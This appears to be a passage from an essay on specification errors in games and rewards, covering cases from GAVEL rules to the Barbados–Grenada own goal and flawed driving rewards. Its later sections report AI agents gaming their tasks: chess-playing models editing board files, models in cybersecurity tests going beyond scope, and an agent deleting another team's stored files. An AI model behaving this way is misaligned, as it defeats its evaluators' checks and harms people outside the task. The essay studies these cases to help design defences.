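Rules that never apply were a common failure in GAVEL. The language model might add dice to the equipment without adding any rule for rolling them. The game then plays exactly as before, so its score does not change. Ludii does not record which rules applied during a game, which makes the fault hard to detect automatically.

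Angelina, a game generator by Michael Cook and Simon Colton, tests whether a new ability lets the player finish a level. As Nelson and colleagues describe it, the system starts with a level that the player cannot finish, adds the ability and searches for a way to the exit. An ability that does nothing fails this test, but one that teleports the player straight to the exit would pass, even though it would make the rest of the game pointless.

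Removing every unused rule might also harm the search. Todd and colleagues point out that a game with unused dice can be a stepping stone, since the next change might add a use for them.

### Written, learned and language-model measures

Hand-written measures have the advantage that people can inspect them, as with the lottery's score for strategic depth. Such measures can also distinguish rule sets that look almost the same. Browne's talk compares four versions of the Māori game Mū Tōrere that differ only in how long a restriction on movement lasts. Three fail, one because of its length, one because it is unfair and one because it is indecisive.

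To measure strategic depth, Browne proposes playing a search program against a copy that gets twice as many simulations, then repeatedly doubling the number for both. If the copy with more simulations keeps winning, the game probably has some strategy to learn. The method correctly detects no strategic depth in the game Last Chance Saloon. It takes about 20 seconds for many games, but 12 hours for full-sized Go. Its results correlate somewhat with BoardGameGeek ratings.

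A plausible theory of fun can still lead to a poor measure of it. Togelius and Schmidhuber reasoned that much of the fun in games comes from learning. Their system, which Nelson and colleagues also describe, therefore rewarded games that random players lose but a learning program gets better at. A game of memorising a long sequence of button presses, with a point for each correct one, would score well even if people found it dull.

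Measures learned from people don't need such a theory, but they depend on what the people judged. Browne's rankings covered games of the kind Ludi can express, a range he called "depressingly limited" in Nathan's (2018) *brief interview with dr cameron browne*. Davidson and colleagues' fitness function, which learned from examples instead of ratings, favoured the most typical games.

Some newer work combines the two approaches. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025) predicts people's ratings of fun from three results of simulated play: how balanced the game is, how much thinking helps, and how long it lasts. The formula includes the square of the length, so it can favour games of medium length. Its predictions fitted people's ratings better than most language models' answers did, with o1 a partial exception. Participants varied more in their ratings of fun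 than in their predictions of who would win, so even a perfect prediction of the average rating would be wrong for many players.

Developers do not fully trust language models as judges. *CreativeGame* (2026) describes a system that improves browser games over several versions. Its reward is based mainly on signals that a program can check because, according to the paper, creativity scores are too subjective to optimise reliably. This makes the reward more stable, but many of these signals measure whether a game works rather than whether it is creative. *Game-Creation-Agents* (2026) keeps the evaluator separate from the agents that build the game. The evaluator receives only the original request and the finished game, so it cannot rely on the agents' account of what they made.

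*RuleSmith* (2026) uses language models more narrowly, to play a small civilisation-building game from its rulebook while a search adjusts the numbers in the rules to balance the two unequal sides. This avoids asking a model to judge whether the game is good. But rules that are balanced for language models may not be balanced for people, who could be better at playing one of the sides.

The human ratings are also limited, because participants in *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) rated each game before playing it. The paper compares language models with more than 450 people on 121 games, mostly new variants of tic-tac-toe. A measure fitted to their ratings would predict which games sound enjoyable before anyone plays them. Yavalath might have received low ratings, because its appeal comes from forced moves that new players discover only once they start to play.

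## How specification errors show up in play

The Yavalath program ran properly and followed the game's rules, so the forced win was a weakness in the rules. Other faults lie in the code, in the translation from text to code, or outside the game, and each kind shows up differently.

| Where the fault lies | Example | The sign in play |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not run | A missing bracket | An error message before the first move |
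| The code runs but is not well-formed | The ball game without a time limit | Play never ends, a player has no move, or somebody cannot win |
| The code departs from the rule text | Checkers in which players may decline a capture | A move or result that the text forbids |
| The text departs from the intention | A point each time the ball enters the bin | Play that obeys the text and that nobody wanted |
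| Something outside the rules can change the state | A chess player who can edit the stored position | A position that the recorded moves do not lead to |

Some cases are hard to classify. The vanishing ball is a coding mistake, although the game is still well-formed. In the Bargaining experiment, the text did not specify the opponent's values, so the invented ones did not contradict it. The golf-ball game's description does not match its program, but the game has no author whose intention could settle which is right. Many reward functions have no rule text beyond a sentence like "walk forward", so an observer can only compare the code with what the designer remembers wanting.

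### What a program can check alone

Parsing needs no knowledge of the goal to find code that cannot run, but it shows very little about whether the code matches the goal. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) describes one round of Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code. The model wrote eight reward functions to train a robot arm to press a button, and all eight passed the check for errors. After training, the robot succeeded in 89% of attempts with the best function and in none with the worst.

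Model checking can test whether a game is well-formed without any knowledge of the goal. Finding where the code departs from the rule text requires tests based on that text, but these tests cannot find a fault in the text itself if the code follows it exactly.

### Barbados against Grenada

On 27 January 1994, Barbados and Grenada played a football match for a place in the finals of the Caribbean Cup. RSSSF's *Shell Caribbean Cup 1994*, part of an archive of football statistics, lists the group's earlier results. A win earned 3 points, and goal difference separated teams with equal points.

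| Team | Matches played | Points | Goal difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grenada | 1 | 3 | +2 |
| Puerto Rico | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| Barbados | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Only the top team went through, so Barbados had to win by two goals. If the score was level after 90 minutes, the teams played extra time, in which the first goal ended the match and counted double in the table. According to Planet Football, the organisers wanted every match to have a winner, and the double goal was supposed to encourage teams to attack in extra time instead of waiting for penalties.

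To treat the match as a game, let reaching the finals be worth 100 and missing them 0. Suppose that Barbados has a 40% chance of scoring first in extra time. If nobody scored, the match would go to penalties, but a shootout could not give Barbados a two-goal win, so Grenada would go through. These are the expected payoffs for each score after 90 minutes:

| Barbados's lead after 90 minutes | Barbados | Grenada |
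|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 100 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 |
| 0 | 40 | 60 |
| Behind | 0 | 100 |

Barbados led 2–0 until Grenada scored in the 83rd minute. At 2–1, Barbados was winning the match but would be eliminated from the tournament. It had scored two goals in 87 minutes, and at that rate it had about a 7% chance of scoring again in the last three and qualifying. An own goal would make the score 2–2 and lead to extra time, unless Grenada scored again before the end of normal time. If Grenada had a 20% chance of doing so, and Barbados had a 40% chance of qualifying from extra time, the own goal gave Barbados a 32% chance of qualifying (0.8 × 40%). Attacking would have been better only if Grenada's chance of scoring was above about 80%.

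In the 87th minute, the Barbados defender Terry Sealey and goalkeeper Horace Stoute passed the ball to each other before Sealey put it into their own net. Grenada's best move was now to score at either end. A goal against Barbados would win the match and an own goal would lose it by one, but either would raise Grenada's payoff from 60 to 100. Grenada spent the last three minutes attacking both goals while Barbados defended both. Barbados then scored in extra time. RSSSF records the score on the pitch, 3–2, while many accounts give 4–2 because the extra-time goal counted twice. The Conversation gives the same account of the lead-up to the own goal.

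In GDL, the unusual rule takes one line. Here `lead` is Barbados's lead as the table counts it, and a list of facts defines `atLeast`:

```
next(lead(2)) :- true(lead(0)) & true(extraTime) & does(random, barbadosScores)

through(barbados) :- true(lead(N)) & atLeast(N, 2)

goal(barbados, 100) :- through(barbados)
goal(barbados, 0) :- ~through(barbados)
goal(grenada, 100) :- ~through(barbados)
goal(grenada, 0) :- through(barbados)
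```

With an ordinary golden goal, the first line would produce `lead(1)`. The game is well-formed either way. It always ends, because the clock stops normal time and extra time, and the program can leave out a shootout that would not change who qualifies. The players always have a move available, since they can stand still. Either team can reach 100, Barbados by winning by two and Grenada by any other result. The code also follows the rule text exactly, so tests based on the text would pass.

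Checking that scoring against the opponent never lowers a team's expected payoff would have exposed the problem, because at 2–2 in normal time a goal for Barbados lowers its payoff from 40 to 0. Most people take this property for granted, but someone would have had to think of writing it down. A program that searched for the best move near the end of the match would have found the own goal without being given the property, although a person would still have had to notice the result and object to it.

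Testing the rule in real matches might not have helped. Kendall and Lenten (2016), in *When Sports Rules Go Awry*, point out that trials of new sports rules are difficult and would probably not reveal every bad case. RSSSF marks five qualifying matches as decided by a double goal, including Grenada's earlier win over Puerto Rico, which finished 1–0 but counted as 2–0. If no goal had counted double, a one-goal win for Barbados would have left all three teams with 3 points and a goal difference of 0. The double-goal rule therefore created both the two-goal target and the strange way of reaching it.

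In a version of the story that circulated by email in 2000, which Snopes collected, the rule instead gives the winner of a penalty shootout a 2–0 victory. That rule would have created much the same incentive, because a draw would also have given a team the chance of a two-goal win.

Grenada's coach, James Clarkson, said "I feel cheated", but FIFA did not punish Barbados, which had broken no rule. The organisers dropped the double goal after the tournament. Other officials have been less forgiving. Kendall and Lenten describe a 1979 cricket match in which Somerset, which could lose narrowly and still stay in the competition, ended its own innings after one over and lost within minutes. Its captain had checked beforehand that this was legal, but the cricket board expelled Somerset from the competition, by 17 votes to 1, for acting against the spirit of the game.

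### Eight checks for a reward

Reward designers have made similar mistakes on more serious problems. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined 19 publications in which programs learned to drive. They studied ten in detail, usually by writing to the researchers, and proposed eight checks for any reward.

| Check | Result or example |
|---|---|
| Does the reward include hints about how to drive, as well as results? | 13 of the 19 publications clearly did this, for example by rewarding a car for staying in the centre of its lane |
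| Does it rank two drives as people would? | 7 of 9 rewards gave a crash halfway a higher score than staying parked |
| Does it accept a reasonable amount of risk? | None of the 9 required safer driving than a drunk teenager's |
| Do trained programs exploit a loophole? | One car always stayed in the centre of the track, even when another line was faster |
| Is something important missing? | A reward for progress alone ignores the passengers' comfort |
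| Does anything count twice? | A collision penalty and a repair penalty both cover damage to the car |
| Did the designers adjust the reward until the learner behaved well? | All 8 groups that described their process had done so |
| Does the publication describe the whole problem? | 1 of 10 did |

Failing any of the first four checks shows that the reward has a fault, while failing one of the others is only a warning.

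The check on risk is stricter than the check on ranking. Suppose a reward gives 1 point per kilometre and nothing for staying parked. With a crash penalty of 3, a crash halfway through a ten-kilometre trip scores 5 − 3 = 2, which beats staying parked. If the designer raises the penalty to 25, the same crash scores −20 and correctly ranks below staying parked. But a car that crashes once every 30 kilometres still averages more than 0, so driving still scores better than parking. Under this reward, driving and parking score equally when the average number of kilometres per crash equals the penalty. A designer who wants 100,000 kilometres between crashes therefore has to set the penalty at 100,000.

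Knox and colleagues calculated this distance for the nine published rewards. They roughly estimated that a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 would be acceptable under even the strictest reward. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real safety standards do not apply.

One objection to a huge penalty is that the learner may never drive at all. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty gradually to its true value during training. They distinguish the reward that defines the task from temporary help for the learner. None of the eight closely studied papers that gave such help had kept the two separate.

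Three years later, *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no other comprehensive framework for validating driving rewards. It also criticized some of the checks as hard to carry out, because nobody can search by hand for every way a reward might encourage bad driving.

### Thirty people write a reward

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched people write rewards for a much simpler task. A simulated agent lives on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. It can eat only when it is not thirsty, and it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty on each step. Its true score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry.

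The 30 participants, including 17 PhD students and seven undergraduates, had studied or used reinforcement learning. In a one-hour session, each chose a learning algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of the agent being hungry or not and thirsty or not. A reward of 1 when the agent was not hungry and 0 when it was would have been adequate, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. But 97% of participants added hints, such as points for not being thirsty.

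More than half (53%) submitted a reward under which the best behaviour was not the best behaviour for the true score. This is one participant's reward:

| | Thirsty | Not thirsty |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry | −1 | 0.3 |
| Not hungry | −0.35 | 1 |

Under this reward the agent does best by staying at the water and drinking forever, although each number looks reasonable alone, with the highest reward for being neither hungry nor thirsty and the lowest for being both. Suppose the food is nine steps away, the longest distance on this participant's grid. Even if the agent gets there before it becomes thirsty, it earns about 2.7 points on the way and 9 from eating, then loses 9 walking back thirsty. The whole trip earns about 3 points in 28 steps, while drinking for 28 steps earns at least 4.

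Most participants (83%) said they were judging how good each state was. Only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time, although the learning algorithm maximises that total. When the food and water were in neighbouring corners, 83% of rewards were correct, but only 47% of rewards were also correct when the two were as far apart as possible. Testing only the first layout would have missed many of the errors.

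Watching a trained agent can lead a designer away from a good reward. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 different rewards, then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8. The rankings of the rewards under the two discount factors were almost uncorrelated (0.07 on a scale from −1 to 1). In the study with people, 22 participants tried several rewards and submitted one that was correct at least in the easy layout. Fifteen of them had dropped a reward that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms.

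The study covers one toy problem, and its participants had an hour. Still, unlike most real tasks, the problem required choosing only four numbers and had a known right answer.

### Testing the reward without training

Training after every change is slow, and Booth and colleagues' results show that it can mislead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) therefore proposes measuring how well a reward agrees with a person's choices between pairs of trajectories, which turns one of Knox and colleagues' checks into a number. If there are no ties, the measure is

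(agreements − disagreements) / (number of pairs)

A reward that agrees with the person on 12 of 15 pairs scores (12 − 3)/15 = 0.6.

In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) asked 11 practitioners to set eight weights in a reward for landing a spacecraft. All of them saw 15 pairs of video clips, an expert's choice in each pair, and each clip's total reward under the current weights. Six also saw a score for how well the reward agreed with the expert's choices. Agents trained on their final rewards landed on the pad in 63% of attempts, against 20% for the other five participants. These groups were very small. The 20% average has a standard error of 20 percentage points, exactly what would result if one participant's reward led to a landing on every attempt and the other four never did.

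The score is reliable only if the choices behind it are. One of the researchers made the choices in this study, and *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* warns that preferences that do not reflect a person's real views can mislead the designer. A reward can also agree with all 15 choices and still fail in a situation that none of the clips shows.

Two older projects address that gap. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) searches for test environments where the current reward might cause bad behaviour. In tests with a simulated designer, some of the useful environments looked easy, including a nearly empty road on which the car crashed. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted in the situations the designer had in mind. In unfamiliar situations, their program considers other goals that fit the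 same evidence and avoids risky plans. The rewards that worked in neighbouring corners but not in opposite ones are a good reason to read rewards this way.

### When language models write the reward

Language models can now do much of this trial and error. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* compares six published methods in which a model writes reward code, a learner trains on it and the model revises the code based on the results. To find out whether high scores meant good behaviour, two of the researchers rated videos of trained robots on whether the robot had done the task and whether it had done it in the way they expected.

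On HumanoidBench, a set of tasks for a simulated humanoid, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark's own reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and videos of the walking and crawling tasks show robots flailing wildly. To check whether the learning process was to blame, the researchers wrote two simple behaviours by hand, rocking in place and hopping while facing backwards, and these earned about as much reward as the trained policies. The benchmark's reward, which the language model was never given, was therefore faulty too, and a better method for maximising it would not have produced a better walk.

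In a simulated care task, a robot scored well for scratching a patient's itch. At one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3,000 newtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause severe pain.

The force is hard to see in a video. People's ratings of success correlated well with the benchmark scores for robot-arm tasks such as pressing a button (0.78), but less well for care tasks (0.36) and the humanoid (0.26). The two raters agreed closely about whether a robot had completed its task (0.83) but less about whether it had done so naturally (0.54). These numbers are rough because there were only two raters, both of them authors. The finding that rocking in place can score about as well as walking does not depend on these ratings.

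Both human and machine reviewers need measurements as well as pictures. During the study, a model judging videos scored clips in which the camera angle hid the result. People noticed the problem and rendered the clips again.

### Editing the board

A chess program can have correct rules for moves and checkmate and still record a false win if the player can change the file that stores the position. In 2025, Palisade Research had language models play Stockfish, a chess engine too strong for them to beat by ordinary play. According to *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026), reasoning models including o1-preview, o3 and DeepSeek R1 edited the game's state or files in a substantial fraction of trials. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried similar tricks only after a hint that normal play would not succeed.

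The models in the chess experiment could not win by playing honestly. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* treats this as the main difference from its own experiment, which puts no such pressure on the model. The chess result therefore gives little idea of how often a model would edit files during a task it could do honestly. To a person, "win at chess" includes playing chess, as Suits would have insisted, but a program that checks only the stored position does not test for that. Knox and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking" because it implies that the learner is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed measure.

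The repair is simple for chess itself. The referee can keep the position where players cannot write to it and accept only moves from them, as the game manager does in general game playing competitions. It can also replay all the moves before declaring a winner.

Newer studies suggest that models also game specifications when their position is not hopeless. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found specification gaming in reasoning models from all the frontier companies. Reinforcement learning for reasoning increased it substantially, as did letting a model reason for longer. Standard countermeasures applied when the models were used did not eliminate it. In most of the test environments, at least one model rarely cheated, so those tasks did not force models to cheat.

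AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, looked for cheating in its cybersecurity tests, in which models search simulated systems for a hidden string of characters. It counted a run as cheating if the model went outside the task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited. According to the Chinese news report *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 of 475 runs (14.1%), GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, GPT-5.5 in 11.4%, Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1% and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. Some models searched the internet for solutions or attacked systems that were not targets. In one case, a configuration mistake had made the task impossible, creating a situation like the one in the chess experiment. The model kept looking for a solution and ran code that contacted services outside AISI's systems.

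These rules were in the instructions, so the fault was not a missing prohibition. The text forbade the actions and the environment allowed them.

The most recent comparison is the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company Gray Swan launched in December 2026. It covers 20 models and gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged across 25 scenarios. In the table, the figure for Gemini 4 Neon comes from Gray Swan, and the rest come from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian news report.

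| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

All the models faced the same scenarios, so the written task alone cannot explain the differences between them. Some models are much better than others at respecting a task's unstated requirements, at least in these tests.

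The percentages combine different kinds of error. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted 9,100 megabytes that another team was still using. The agent did not touch the scorer, but it broke an unstated condition, much like a robot that knocks over a vase on its way to the bin. Protecting the scorer would prevent tampering but not deletions like this one.

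### Which defence suits which error

| Error | Defence that works best | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The code does not run | Parsing | Code that runs and rewards the wrong thing |
| The game is not well-formed | Model checking, or random play if the game is too large | Swapped payoffs |
| The code departs from the text | Held-out tests | Rules that no test uses |
| The text departs from the intention | Trial optimisation, followed by human review of the highest-scoring play | Harm that reviewers cannot see |
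| The state can change from outside | A protected state, a replay of the moves and human review of what the player did | Routes that nobody has thought of |

Trial optimisation means letting a program maximise the score in a simulator before anyone relies on the specification. It has to come before human review because ordinary play may look fine, as the first 80 minutes of the Barbados football match would have to anyone watching. The optimiser also has to be good enough to find problems, and Ludi was not good enough to find the one in Yavalath. A designer who later switches to a stronger learner should therefore repeat the test.

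Reviewing every run by hand is rarely possible, so evaluators use language models to search the records. AISI calls its cheating rates lower bounds because its automated monitor may miss cases. NIST, the US standards agency, had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reported, which removes false alarms, but it warns that its search tool may also have missed some cases.

When a reviewer finds bad play, Knox and colleagues' method can help show whether the specification or the learner is at fault. The designer edits the recorded trajectory just enough to remove the bad behaviour, then scores both versions. If the bad version scores higher, the specification probably has a loophole. If the good version scores higher, the specification ranks those two correctly and the learner is more likely at fault. By this test, the robot that scores by repeatedly dropping the ball in the bin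 and lifting it out needs a new reward, while the robot that goes to the bin's old corner needs different training.
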